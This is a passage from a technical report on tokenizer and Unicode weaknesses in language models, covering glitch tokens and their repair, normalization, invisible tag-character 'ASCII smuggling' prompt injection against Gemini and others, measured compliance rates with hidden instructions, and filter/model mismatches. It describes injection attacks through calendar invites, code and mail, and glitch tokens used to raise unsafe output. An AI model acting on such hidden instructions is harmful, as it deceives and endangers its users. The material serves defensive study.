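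Most models have one table of vectors for reading tokens and another for predicting them. Many developers also train with weight decay, which shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every step, while updates from the training data restore the useful ones. If each step shrinks a token's vector by 0.001 percent and no update restores it, the vector has less than 1 percent of its original length after 500,000 steps. In a model with separate tables and weight decay, a very short vector in the reading table is a sign that its token rarely or never appeared in training.

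GPT-2 and some others use a single table for both jobs, and there the length is less useful. Every training step also lowers the score of each token that would have been the wrong prediction, so tokens that are never the right prediction all drift in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the vectors of some tokens that are certainly unused to get a reference vector u, and compare every other vector a with it:

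distance = 1 − (a · u) / (‖a‖ ‖u‖).

The result is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. With u = (3, 4), a token whose vector is (6, 8) scores 0 and looks undertrained, while a token whose vector is (4, −3) scores 1.

A suspicious vector does not prove that the model misbehaves, so they tested the 2 percent of tokens with the most suspicious vectors. They used repetitive prompts in which a normal token would be very likely to come next, and counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1 percent in every prompt. Because OLMo's training data is public, they could also compare their vector measures with the number of times each token had appeared in training. The measures tracked those counts from the rarest tokens to the most common. Prompting with all 49,575 testable tokens confirmed 191, of which 175 were already on the shortlist of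 993.

In most models, the confirmed tokens made up between 0.1 and 1 percent of the vocabulary. Apart from a large vocabulary, the main cause was a mismatch between the text used to train the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. The developers of GPT-NeoX 20B used the same collection for both, and Land and Bartolo confirmed 10 tokens. OLMo uses nearly the same tokenizer with different training data, and had 178 in the main survey. Qwen1.5 32B, whose developers extended a large OpenAI tokenizer, had 2,450.

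The survey applied the test for canonical sequences to single token IDs to find and exclude tokens that no text can produce. More than 1,400 emoji tokens in Cohere's Command R models failed the test. These tokens waste space in the vocabulary, but an attacker who can submit only text cannot produce them.

Two of the survey's findings concern control tokens. Some reserved tokens that should never have occurred in training evidently did. The likely cause is that code and tutorials quote such markers and tokenizers turned the quotations into the reserved IDs, so a shared encoder can contaminate a model's training as well as its prompts. The other finding is that StarCoder2's tokenizer lacks an entry for one of the byte values that Unicode text can contain, and substitutes the end-of-document token for it. Text that contains no marker can therefore break the first guarantee, and a filter that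 searches for marker strings would not detect it.

Developers can prevent most of these problems. Land and Bartolo advise them to draw the tokenizer's text from the same sources as the model's training text, to process both in the same way, and to check for undertrained tokens after a small trial run, while the vocabulary is still easy to change. They also suggest limiting how much a single document can contribute to a merge.

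### What the vectors of gpt-oss show

OpenAI does not publish its training data, but its gpt-oss models are open-weight and share a tokenizer with GPT-5. An analysis from September 2025 measured the lengths of the models' roughly 200,000 token vectors and found about 936 that were very short, at around 2, while the longest exceeded 200. The 936 are not a count of words that confuse the model, because nearly all of them belong to entries one would expect to be unused, such as reserved tokens and single bytes that rarely or never occur in valid text.

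The entries that looked most out of place were phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites, some of which had unusually long vectors. The analysis tested five OpenAI models by having them translate 50 such entries, four times each. The models recognized some reliably and others never. Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly, so the phrases were not too obscure to translate. The analysis concluded that the recognized phrases had been in OpenAI's training data. The models recognized phrases more often when they had more search results on GitHub (correlation 0.448), which is weak evidence that some of that data came from GitHub.

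Readers objected that many things affect a vector's length. A short vector indicates an unused token only if the developers applied weight decay to the reading table and kept it separate from the predicting table. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI trained these models. Land and Bartolo had already found exceptions. They had to rely on the predicting table for the first version of OLMo because it was trained without weight decay. In GPT-NeoX, decay affected only the vectors in use at each step, so unused ones never shrank close to zero.

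Translation is a better test than length of whether a token appeared in the training data. A model does not receive a token's letters, so if it can translate a one-token phrase, it must have learned the meaning from training. Failure to translate is much weaker evidence that the token was absent, since a few occurrences may teach the model very little. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 replied with a Malayalam word that means "people", which suggests that a model can learn roughly what a token means without learning how to reproduce it.

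### Two definitions with very different counts

An under-trained token is one that was rare or absent in training. Most later studies instead define glitch tokens by behaviour, and count any token on which a model fails a test, whatever the cause. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) classified the symptoms and added spelling and length to the original test of repetition. In their GlitchPatch study of October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked ten models to repeat every entry in their vocabularies, spell it out, and count its characters. They counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tests.

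| Model | What counts as a glitch token | Tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | confirmed by Land and Bartolo | 556 | 0.43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | fails repetition | 11,733 | 9.15% |
| | fails repetition or spelling | 16,579 | 12.93% |
| | fails any of the three | 22,026 | 17.17% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | fails repetition | 16,884 | 6.80% |
| | fails repetition or spelling | 23,706 | 9.55% |
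| | fails any of the three | 29,451 | 11.86% |

The two Llama models have vocabularies of the same size, but the broadest definition of a glitch token gives about 40 times as many as Land and Bartolo confirmed. Even when the only test is whether a model can repeat a token, the count varies widely with how strict the test is. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) tested each token with one prompt on the chat version of Llama-2-7B, and 4,743 of 31,771 failed. Land and Bartolo had confirmed only 20 for Llama 2 7B, because they tested a shortlist and required failure across several prompts.

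Many of the extra failures probably reflect the model's general ability more than undertrained vectors. Llama-3.1-70B has the same tokenizer as the 8B version but 28 percent fewer glitch tokens. About a quarter of the 8B model's glitch tokens fail only the length test, and language models are generally poor at counting characters. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80 percent of each vocabulary passes that test, so the failures must be specific to certain tokens. They are, but those tokens may be hard to count because they are long. The broader definition is still the relevant one because the third guarantee concerns behaviour, but the 17.17 percent figure does not measure the share of the vocabulary that an attacker could use.

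### A strange answer without a faulty token

In July 2026, a post titled *Opus 5 Glitch Text* described a short message, made only of ordinary words and punctuation, that led Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to write what looked like somebody else's prompt. When the author asked where this text had come from, the model replied that the user had sent it. The author first suspected a leak of other people's messages, then concluded that the model was continuing the message, as a base model would, instead of answering it.

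Readers who tried to reproduce this had mixed results. One saw the behaviour about 70 percent of the time. Another failed more than 30 times in Anthropic's chat application, then succeeded through the API. Some readers reported that Anthropic had patched the application.

Tang and colleagues cite the post as evidence that glitch tokens persist in current models, but the post doesn't identify a faulty vocabulary entry. Only a test of the individual tokens could show that one of them caused the strange output. A glitch token should cause trouble in many contexts, so an obvious test would be to have the model repeat and spell each word of the message separately. The discussion includes no such test, and the words are so common that they almost certainly appeared often in training. One reader suggested that the model was confused about roles, which fits the symptoms better. In that case, the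 episode belongs with the evidence on how models recognize the boundaries between speakers rather than the evidence on vocabulary.

### Repair by substituting other tokens

Since many models can handle unusual segmentations, a provider could avoid a glitch token by splitting the same text into different tokens. The simplest way is to delete the merge rule that produces the glitch token. Suppose ID 5, the toy token for ab, is a glitch token. Without the rule that joins a and b, the tokenizer encodes ab as 1, 2, and those tokens may be well trained. But deleting the rule also changes the encoding of abc, which relied on it. Now b and c merge first, so abc becomes 1, 7 instead of 6.

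Tang and colleagues tried this on two models, deleting the last merge rule of every glitch token. On Llama-3.1-8B, the deletions repaired 36.82 percent of glitch tokens but broke 9.73 percent of normal ones. Because normal tokens are far more numerous, this meant about 8,100 repairs and about 10,300 new failures, and the share of glitch tokens rose from 17.17 to 18.91 percent. On Qwen3.8-27B, the share rose from 11.86 to 12.74 percent. The deletions there broke the word "Infrastructure", which the tokenizer builds from the glitch token "rastructure". Deleting more rules to break the tokens into smaller pieces did more damage without reliably repairing more glitch tokens.

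GlitchPatch does not change the merge rules. The tokenizer encodes the text as usual, and a lookup table then replaces the ID of each known glitch token. In the toy case, the table replaces 5 with 1, 2, while abc is still encoded as 6. The new sequence must decode to the same text as the old one: D(R(E(x))) = D(E(x)) for every text x, where R is the replacement step.

The difficult part is choosing the replacements. Any sequence of normal tokens that spells the same bytes is a candidate, including sequences that the merge rules would never produce. A quick estimate narrows the candidates to eight, and the model then answers 12 test prompts with each. The score of a replacement is

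U = f/12 − 2(r/p) − 0.02(a/8),

where f is the number of prompts it fixes, r the number it breaks, p the number that the original token passed, and a the number of tokens it adds. Suppose the original passed 6 prompts, and a replacement with one additional token fixes 5 and breaks 1. Its score is 0.417 − 0.333 − 0.003, or about 0.08, which is above the required 0.05. If it broke 2 prompts, the score would be about −0.25. An accepted replacement must also pass seven other prompts without a single failure.

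Across the ten models, GlitchPatch repaired 85.10 percent of glitch tokens on average and reduced their share of the vocabulary from 14.88 to 2.27 percent. No normal token got worse, because the test presents one token at a time and the table never alters normal tokens. A more informative test used sentences that contained a repaired token and asked about the normal words around it. Of 1,500 answers on three models, 6 changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong, so the repair had little effect on how the models handled the surrounding words.

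The table cannot repair 5 percent of the glitch tokens on Qwen3.8-27B, because they are so short that no other combination of normal tokens spells them. It also works only for one tokenizer and one set of weights, so a provider has to rebuild it after further training. Building it took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight processors. Like a safe encoding of forged markers, the repair is lost if a later component decodes the prompt and encodes it again.

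### Repairs inside the model

Three earlier methods change the model instead of its input. *GlitchProber* (2024) corrects abnormal values in the middle layers while the model runs. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) developed GlitchEdit in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*. It changes the glitch token's vector, and they describe the edit as a blend of that vector with those of normal neighbours. GlitchCleaner adds a small trained network, with less than 0.1 percent as many parameters as the model, to some of the later layers and switches it on only when the prompt contains a known glitch token.

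The table gives results from the GlitchPatch study, which ran all four methods on the same ten models.

| Method | Glitch tokens repaired | Normal tokens broken | Average slowdown | Hours to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 24.63% | 382 | 9.2% | 2.19 |
| GlitchEdit | 58.39% | 182 | none | 4.28 |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.73% | 713 | 1.0% | 10.41 |
| GlitchPatch | 85.10% | 0 | under 0.1% | 0.89 |

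The ten vocabularies contain almost 1.6 million normal tokens, so even GlitchCleaner broke fewer than one in 2,000 of them. The methods differ more importantly in the share of glitch tokens they repair and in the practical drawbacks of altering a model that a provider has already tested and deployed.

GlitchPatch's developers made this comparison themselves, and results for the older methods vary widely between studies. *GlitchProber* reported an average repair rate of 50.06 percent on five models, twice the figure in the table. Fan and colleagues found that a simple version of GlitchProber cut a model's speed from 66 to 12 tokens per second, a far larger slowdown than 9.2 percent. That version also reduced Yi-6B-Chat's score on school mathematics problems from 40.71 to 11.22.

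The 86.88 percent figure reported in GlitchCleaner also warrants some caution. Fan and colleagues trained the added network on the failing tokens with the same prompt wording that had identified them, then tested whether the model answered correctly. Some of the success may come from learning the answers to that one question. The lower figure in the later comparison, which also tested spelling and length, is consistent with this.

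### How strong the security evidence is

There is good evidence that glitch tokens make models unreliable. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens on each of five models and tested them in three realistic tasks: answering a question about a named thing, copying a sentence, and completing code that used the string as a name. On average, 70.7 percent of the tokens caused at least one failure. GlitchPatch raised accuracy from 45.2 to 67.8 percent. In one example, a model described an icon library correctly when its name contained a space, but mistook it for a fort-building game when the space was removed. An attacker who can choose a product name or fill in a database field might be able to cause such an error, although the study measured accidental failures, not attacks.

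In ordinary use the effect is much smaller, and a glitch token matters mainly when the answer depends on that exact string. Even under the broad definition, only 1.9 percent of questions in four general benchmarks contained a glitch token. GlitchPatch altered the input for 489 questions across the ten models and changed the outcome of seven, improving five and worsening two.

The link to unsafe output is less certain. Tang and colleagues wrote 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models and included one randomly chosen glitch token in each request. A judge model, whose ratings had matched those of human reviewers on 93 of 100 sample replies, rated 23.4 percent of the replies unsafe without GlitchPatch and 6.1 percent with it. The requests were worded identically in both conditions, so the different token IDs must account for the drop.

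However, the study does not report how often the models gave unsafe replies to the same requests without a glitch token, so it cannot show how much inserting one raises the risk. It also had no control that split an ordinary word in the same way, like the matched control in the experiment on forged markers. Some of the improvement might therefore come from the unusual segmentation rather than from removing a faulty token.

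*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, by many of the same researchers, reports a much higher starting rate of unsafe output, an average of 96.36 percent across the models tested, which GlitchEdit reduced to 2.87 percent. That study examined deliberate exploitation, while the later one placed tokens at random, so the 96.36 percent figure can't be used to estimate the effect of a stray glitch token. The researchers also found that the risk carries over to models with other tokenizers. An undertrained vector cannot easily explain this, because a different tokenizer will often divide the string into different tokens. Something about the strings themselves may contribute. The team reported its findings to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

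Land and Bartolo found an under-trained token that appeared to make GPT-4o produce the control token that ends a text. They report this only in passing, and OpenAI has since replaced the model. But it agrees with the earlier finding that an ordinary token's vector can have a turn marker's full effect on Llama-3.1, and it suggests that an ordinary token can acquire such an effect from too little training.

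## Unicode normalization and characters people cannot see

The fourth guarantee is that the model receives the text a person sees. It can fail even when every token works properly, because a person reads glyphs, the shapes that software draws on the screen, while the model receives tokens made from the underlying code points.

Suppose the toy language gains a fifth character, which is invisible and has ID 9. If someone puts it between the a and the b of abc, a reader still sees abc. But a and b are no longer adjacent, so the first merge rule does not apply, and the tokenizer joins b and c instead. The model receives 1, 9, 7 rather than 6.

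A tokenizer that preserves an invisible character is working correctly, because an exact tokenizer loses nothing. Exactness therefore works against the fourth guarantee. To make the model's text match the screen, software has to alter the text, either before it reaches the tokenizer or in the tokenizer's own normalization step.

### The four standard forms

Unicode normalization is designed for characters that can be written as more than one sequence of code points, not for characters people cannot see. For example, é can be a single code point or an ordinary e followed by a combining accent, a code point that adds a mark to the letter before it. The two versions look the same on a screen, but a program that compares code points treats them as different.

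The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), which is part of the Unicode Standard, defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same character and should always look and behave alike. For example, é can be stored as one code point or as an e followed by a combining accent. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers variants that may look different, such as superscripts, joined letters like the single character for "fi", and the full-width Latin letters that East Asian typesetting uses to match the width of Chinese characters.

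To normalize a string, a program repeatedly replaces composite characters with their parts until none can be split further, then sorts the combining marks into a fixed order. These steps produce the two forms whose names end in D (decomposed). For the two that end in C (composed), the program then rejoins letters and marks wherever a single code point exists for the pair. If the form's name contains a K, the program also replaces compatibility variants.

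| Form | é as one code point | e and a combining accent | Full-width a |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFD | e and accent | e and accent | unchanged |
| NFC | é | é | unchanged |
| NFKD | e and accent | e and accent | ordinary a |
| NFKC | é | é | ordinary a |

Each form gives the same result for both spellings of é, so a program can compare normalized strings directly. NFC usually changes little, and much existing text already conforms to it. The K forms lose information. For example, they turn 10⁵ into 105, and a model that receives 105 cannot tell that the sender wrote 10⁵. The Unicode Consortium warns that they "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares them to converting between capital and lowercase letters, which is useful for matching but not always appropriate for the text itself.

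### What normalization leaves in place

The four Unicode normalization forms reorder combining marks and otherwise change only characters for which the standard lists a replacement or a combination. They never change ASCII text. Most invisible characters have no listed replacement, so all four forms leave them unchanged. One exception is the no-break space, which NFKC and NFKD turn into an ordinary space.

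Normalization treats lookalikes similarly, merging two characters when the standard regards them as the same character with two code points. The ohm sign becomes the Greek capital omega, and the ångström sign becomes a capital A with a ring. No normalization form merges the Latin a with the Cyrillic а, because they are different letters that share a shape, and merging them would replace letters in Russian text. If the a in the toy string abc came from another alphabet, the tokenizer would fail to merge a and b, as it did with the invisible character. Detecting such cases requires a separate table of lookalikes or a rule against words that mix alphabets.

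Security writers often use "normalization" in a wider sense, which can mislead developers. Microsoft (2026) advises operators of mail filters to "normalize before you match", meaning they should strip or fold invisible characters before searching for suspicious words. None of the four standard forms does that for most of these characters, so a developer who followed the advice by calling a standard normalization function would still let most of them through.

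### Why checks must come after the last change

Suppose a filter rejects any message that contains the toy marker @@. An attacker can get past it by writing full-width at signs (＠＠) instead. If the tokenizer then applies NFKC, it converts them to ordinary at signs. With Hugging Face's defaults, these would match an @@ entry that lacks the "special" label and produce ID 8. The marker would reach the model because the filter checked the message before normalization changed it.

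Normalizing text after filtering it can also undo the filter's protection. One filter that Yang and colleagues tested protects against forged markers by replacing their characters with full-width lookalikes. Applying NFKC afterward would restore the original characters.

The Unicode Consortium shows that any chain of normalizations has the same effect as a single one, which is a K form (NFKC or NFKD) if any step in the chain is. One K-form step anywhere on the way to the model is therefore enough to replace compatibility characters with their ordinary equivalents. An operator whose filter uses NFC learns little from knowing that the next program also uses NFC, because any later component, including the serving engine, could apply a K form. Serving engines do not all normalize in the same way.

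Two strings can each be in normal form while their combination is not, for instance when the first ends in e and the second begins with a combining accent. Chat templates routinely join strings, so checking each piece separately can miss unnormalized text where they meet. Deleting a character can cause the same problem, because it joins the text on either side. If an invisible character stands between an e and a combining accent, removing it brings the two together, and the text needs normalizing again.

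The safest arrangement is therefore for the software to assemble the untrusted text, remove what it is designed to remove, normalize the result, and repeat the last two steps until neither changes anything. Only then does it run its checks, and it passes exactly the text it checked to the tokenizer. Differences between Unicode versions matter much less. Since version 4.1, the standard has guaranteed that characters included in two versions normalize the same way in both, so two programs can disagree only about characters that one of them is too old to support.

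### How hidden text reaches an assistant

Much of the trouble with invisible text in AI systems has come from the tag block, a range of Unicode code points that holds an invisible counterpart for each printable ASCII character. The block was originally meant to label the language of a text, a use that is now largely obsolete. The flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales still use it, because each is a black flag followed by invisible letters that name the region.

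Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* quotes a description of an early demonstration in which invisible instructions inside a simple text made ChatGPT create an image. The explanation given there is that the training data contained such characters. A tokenizer that works on bytes can encode them even if the training data did not contain them, but the model still has to learn that they correspond to ordinary letters. Once it has, anyone who can place text in a web page, an email or a shared document can include text for the model that human readers will not see. Security researchers call this ASCII smuggling, after the standard set of English characters that the tag characters mirror.

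With this attack, a person can review a text without seeing everything the model will read. The hidden instruction consists of ordinary tokens, so the attack needs no forged marker and a safe encoder for control tokens does not stop it.

Formatting can also hide text made of ordinary characters. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* describes the attack as white text at font size zero on a white background. Removing invisible code points does not stop this technique. The tokenizer cannot help either, because the formatting has usually been removed by the time the text arrives. Only software that compares the text with the displayed page could find the discrepancy.

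### FireTail's tests and the dispute with Google

In September 2025 FireTail, a company that sells security monitoring for AI systems, tested six assistants with tag characters. ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude resisted, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek acted on the hidden text. Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini* credits the three that resisted with cleaning their input. Cyber Security News writes more cautiously that they "appear to scrub" the characters. The caution is sensible because an outside tester cannot easily tell whether a product removes the characters or its model receives and ignores them.

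The Gemini finding drew the most attention because Gemini can read a user's mail and calendar. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, the researcher vict0ni's own account, describes a calendar invitation that showed one title to the person invited, while Gemini reported a longer one that included the hidden words. Hidden text could also replace the organizer, description and meeting link that Gemini reported to the user. The attack worked once the invitation reached the victim's calendar, even if the victim did not accept it.

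FireTail reported this to Google on 18 September, according to BeyondMachines' *Cybersecurity experts warn of ASCII smuggling prompt injection vulnerability*, and Google declined to act. Google's reasons are public only through FireTail's account. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google as replying that the attack "can only result in social engineering", which means deceiving a person instead of breaking into a system, and that a change "would not make our users less prone to such attacks".

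Jeremy Snider, FireTail's chief executive, answered that removing a means of social engineering does make users safer. He recommended that organizations consider turning off Gemini's automatic access to Gmail and Google Calendar until Google fixed the problem. Amazon Web Services (AWS) also treats the problem as the developer's responsibility. Its *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* describes protections against smuggling as "fundamental components" of critical applications. Both companies have a commercial interest in the issue, since FireTail sells a product that detects such text and AWS sells services that can block or remove it.

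Google's description fits the calendar demonstration, which ended with a person hearing something false, but it is a weaker argument for leaving the behaviour alone. People defend themselves against social engineering mainly by looking closely at a message, and even a close look at this invitation would have revealed nothing. The false details also reached the user through an assistant they had reason to trust. When an assistant can send mail or run programs, hidden text might lead it to act without anyone being deceived, although the calendar demonstration did not show this.

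Late in 2025, Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* found the same weakness in Antigravity, Google's programming tool, where human code reviewers would not see instructions hidden in source code. The blog's author had first reported the problem when Gemini was still called Bard. He writes that Google had not addressed it in the model or the API, so every application built on Gemini inherited it. FireTail's *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) reports that a related trick affected Gemini and Grok in January but not four other assistants. Google does not appear to have announced a fix since then. The published tests are older than Google's current models, so they don't show how those models behave.

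### How often models follow invisible instructions

FireTail's tests gave a yes-or-no result for each product. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, March 2026) measured how often models act on invisible text, and under what conditions. The test reverses a CAPTCHA, which is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, because only the machine can read the instruction.

The test consists of 30 trivia questions. Each has a visible correct answer, but invisible characters in the question encode an instruction to give a different one. A reply counted as compliance if it contained the hidden answer and not the visible one. Graves used two families of invisible characters, the tag block and a group of zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. The system prompt contained no hint, a hint that hidden characters were present, or full instructions for reading them. A fourth condition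 combined the full instructions with a more aggressive hidden message that included a command to ignore earlier instructions. Graves tested five models through their developers' APIs, with and without a tool for running Python code, and collected 8,308 outputs.

| Model | Complied without the tool | Complied with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
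| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool helps because a model can write a short program that converts the hidden characters into readable ones, instead of recognizing them itself. Graves calls tool access the dominant factor, but these averages combine four conditions, three of which included a hint. Without a hint, no model complied more than 1.1 percent of the time when it lacked the tool, and compliance with the tool ranged from 0 to 11 percent. With both a hint and the tool, compliance reached 98 to 100 percent in the most susceptible combinations. So the tool made a large difference mainly when models were given a hint that there was something to decode.

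An attacker who controls only a web page or an email cannot write the system prompt, so the conditions without a hint are closest to that situation, and compliance in them was low. The conditions with a hint correspond to an attacker who can also influence something the model treats as background, such as a tool description. Graves therefore reads the high figures as a measure of what models can decode when told to, and the low ones as a measure of how readily they do it unprompted.

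Graves's comparison of the mild and the aggressive hidden message doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, because the aggressive message always came with full decoding instructions, while the figure for the mild one also includes cases with partial hints or none. On Claude Sonnet 4, compliance was 43.7 percent for the mild message and 59.6 percent for the aggressive one. Graves takes this as a possible sign that commanding language overrides the model's safety training, but the hints alone could account for the increase. The result on Claude Opus 4 is better evidence about the wording, because compliance fell from 32.0 to 23.9 percent despite the extra help.

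The two developers' models differed in which characters they could use. With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 complied in about 70 percent of cases with zero-width characters and almost never with tag characters. Claude Opus 4 complied every time with tag characters and in 48 to 68 percent of cases with zero-width characters. Graves suspects that differences in the tokenizers or the training data explain this, but did not inspect either.

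The Claude result seems to contradict FireTail, which had listed Claude among the assistants that resisted tag characters. A likely explanation is that FireTail tested a finished product, while Graves sent text to the models through an API. If the product removed the characters and the API did not, both results would be correct, and developers who built on the API would not have the product's protection. The low rates without a hint may not apply to Gemini, which Graves did not test. In FireTail's calendar demonstration, Gemini read the hidden words without decoding instructions.

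All five models are now old. The test used only hidden instructions to give a harmless wrong answer, so it measures whether the hidden channel works, not whether a model would carry out harmful instructions sent through it. The automatic grading was also rough. It marked only 62 to 90 percent of answers correct on questions with no hidden text, partly because long replies did not match the expected word.

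### The same characters in phishing mail

Microsoft built a search for tag characters in email to find hidden instructions to AI assistants. The search instead found a large phishing campaign offering business loans and credit lines. In the emails Microsoft sampled, the tag characters contained no hidden message. The senders had placed a single invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that a filter looking for the whole word would not find it.

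As in the toy example, an invisible character can change how a tokenizer splits a word. A filter based on machine learning may recognize "funding" as a single token or a short sequence of tokens. If the word has an invisible character in the middle, the filter may instead receive two fragments with a rare token between them. The same change could disrupt a guard model.

The search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. During the first weeks, the campaign sent between 1 million and 2.37 million messages each weekday and almost none at weekends. Weekday volume had fallen by about 80 percent by late March, and the main phase ended after 15 May. TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* points out that Microsoft gives two dates for the peak, 11 and 26 February. The two are compatible because the earlier date comes from a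 chart that covers only the weeks just before and after the campaign began.

Microsoft reports that its mail filter flagged more than 99 percent of the messages through layers that did not depend on detecting the tag characters. Those layers verify the sender's identity, check the reputation of the sender and the links, and classify the content. The filter can also take a picture of a message and extract the text a person would see.

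TNW's conclusion that the evasion failed is fair for Microsoft's filter as a whole, although even 1 percent of the campaign's peak volume would have been more than 20,000 messages a day. The overall result does not show how well the invisible characters worked against a filter that checks only text, because a sender with a bad reputation gets flagged whatever the wording. A better test compares the same message with and without the characters. ActiveCampaign, the marketing service that the campaign used to send its mail, told Microsoft that it had run this comparison and that its moderation system reached the same verdicts either way, but it gave no numbers.

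Splitting words with invisible characters is an old practice, which Microsoft's *Trend-spotting email techniques* (2021) described in phishing mail. The later campaign differed in its scale and in its use of the tag block, which AI security research had made well known. Using tag characters may have been a mistake, because they are so rare in legitimate mail that their presence is suspicious. The false alarms from the first version of Microsoft's search all came from messages containing the flag of England, Scotland or Wales. After Microsoft excluded those flags, the remaining matches from before the campaign came mostly from mail security systems, mailbox providers and researchers testing the technique.

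### Removing the characters

AWS recommends removing tag characters before the text reaches the model, but warns that a common method, deleting them in a single pass, is faulty in Java. Java stores each tag character as two halves. Deleting one can bring together two stray halves, which then form another, much as deleting a marker in StruQ's filter could leave a new marker behind. AWS's version repeats the deletion until the text stops changing. It also discards stray halves, because some models can reconstruct a character from them. Python stores text differently, so a single pass is enough there.

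An application can also block the whole message instead of cleaning it. Amazon's guardrail service can detect or block text with tag characters but does not pass on a cleaned version. Blocking stops an attack from going unnoticed, but it also rejects harmless messages that contain one of the three flags, so AWS advises developers to test it on their normal traffic first. Cleaning lets the message through with a small loss. For example, the flag of Wales loses its invisible letters and reaches the model as a plain black flag.

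Removing every invisible character would do more harm. Graves points out that some Indic scripts and many emoji use a zero-width joiner, which affects how neighbouring characters combine. A family emoji can consist of several people linked by joiners, and removing the joiners splits it into separate figures. In Hindi, the removal may affect ordinary words, so a policy that looks harmless when developers test it in English can damage text in other languages.

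| Policy | Hidden text it leaves | Cost to honest text |
|---|---|---|
| Apply NFC only | nearly all | very small |
| Remove tag characters | text in other invisible characters | three flags turn black |
| Remove tag characters except in the three flags | text in other invisible characters | very small |
| Block messages with tag characters | text in other invisible characters | rejects messages with the three flags |
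| Remove all invisible characters | text that formatting or lookalikes disguise | damages some Indic text and many emoji |

An exception for flags has to match the three complete sequences exactly, because a looser rule would leave room for other hidden text. For the remaining invisible characters, Graves recommends looking for the patterns that hidden messages produce instead of banning whole categories. This approach allows a single joiner inside a Hindi word but not a long run of zero-width characters in an English sentence. It leaves legitimate text alone, but it can miss patterns that aren't yet known.

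Invisible text leaves better evidence than a forged control token. A log of the original text still contains every invisible character, and a reader can see them with software that displays code points. An application that cleans its input should therefore keep a copy of the original and show human reviewers the cleaned version that the model receives.

If each application has to clean its own text, some developers will forget, or will clean the user's messages but not the web pages and files that an agent fetches. A model provider could clean the text for every application in the API. But the provider does not know whether a given customer needs flags, Hindi or an exact copy of a suspicious email for analysis, so a narrow default rule, such as removing tag characters outside the three flags, is easier to justify than a broad one.

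## When a filter and a model read the same text differently

Cleaning the text in one place does not ensure that a filter and the model behind it read the same thing, which is the fifth guarantee. The filter may receive different text from the model. It may receive the same text but split it into different tokens. Or it may receive the same tokens and attach a different meaning to them. In the toy system, the three mismatches could look like this:

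| Mismatch | Filter | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Different text | receives ab | receives abc |
| Different tokens | splits abc into a, bc | receives abc as one token |
| Different reading | receives ID 6 and judges it harmless | receives ID 6 and acts on it as a command |

Engineers can ensure that the filter and the model receive the same text and tokens by changing the software around them. The two may still interpret that input differently because of what each learned in training, and no encoder can rule that out.

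### Different text

Like invisible characters and late normalization, ordinary chat software can cause this mismatch. Most applications store a conversation as a list of messages, and the server applies the chat template to the whole list again on every turn. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), a post about training software for agents, describes how this changes the text. A model may write a tool call with no spaces after the commas. The server parses the call into a data structure, and on the next turn the template writes it out with spaces.

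The default templates of some reasoning models, including Qwen3 and Kimi K2, also delete any reasoning from before the latest user message. Some agent programs send terminal output or error notices as user messages, so each of these can erase reasoning the model has just produced.

According to vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, some parsers correct errors in a tool call's format, which hides the model's mistake. A filter on the stored message then checks the repaired call, while a filter on the raw output checks the faulty one.

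Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, constructed 15 cases to test whether a conversation's text changes when it is processed again. Applying the template again changed the text in 4 of 6 cases, and parsing and rewriting a tool call changed it in all 9. The cases show that the text can change, but not how often it does in real traffic.

Most of these changes are harmless, since an extra space rarely alters what a request means. But a filter approves only the string it receives, and the model may receive a different one on the next turn. The difference is larger in long-running agents that replace old turns with a short summary, which Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes as increasingly standard. The summary is new text, so a filter that checked only the original messages has not checked it.

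### Three ways to split a word

A guard model and the main model can split the same string differently if their tokenizers use different algorithms. Byte-pair encoding applies its merge rules in order. WordPiece, which Google's language model BERT uses, takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of a word, then repeats this with the rest. Unigram gives every piece a probability estimated from training text and chooses the split whose probabilities have the highest product.

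Suppose a toy guard has the pieces a, b, c, ab and bc, but none for abc.

| Algorithm | How it splits | Result for abc |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | joins b and c first | a, bc |
| WordPiece | takes the longest piece from the left | ab, c |
| Unigram | takes the most probable split | depends on the probabilities |

Suppose a Unigram tokenizer assigns probability 0.3 to `a`, 0.2 to `b`, and 0.1 each to `c`, `ab` and `bc`. For the text `abc`, the split `a`, `bc` scores 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, while `ab`, `c` scores 0.01 and `a`, `b`, `c` scores 0.006, so the tokenizer uses `a`, `bc`. If `a` and `c` swapped probabilities, it would use `ab`, `c`. In normal use, all three algorithms always split a given text the same way.

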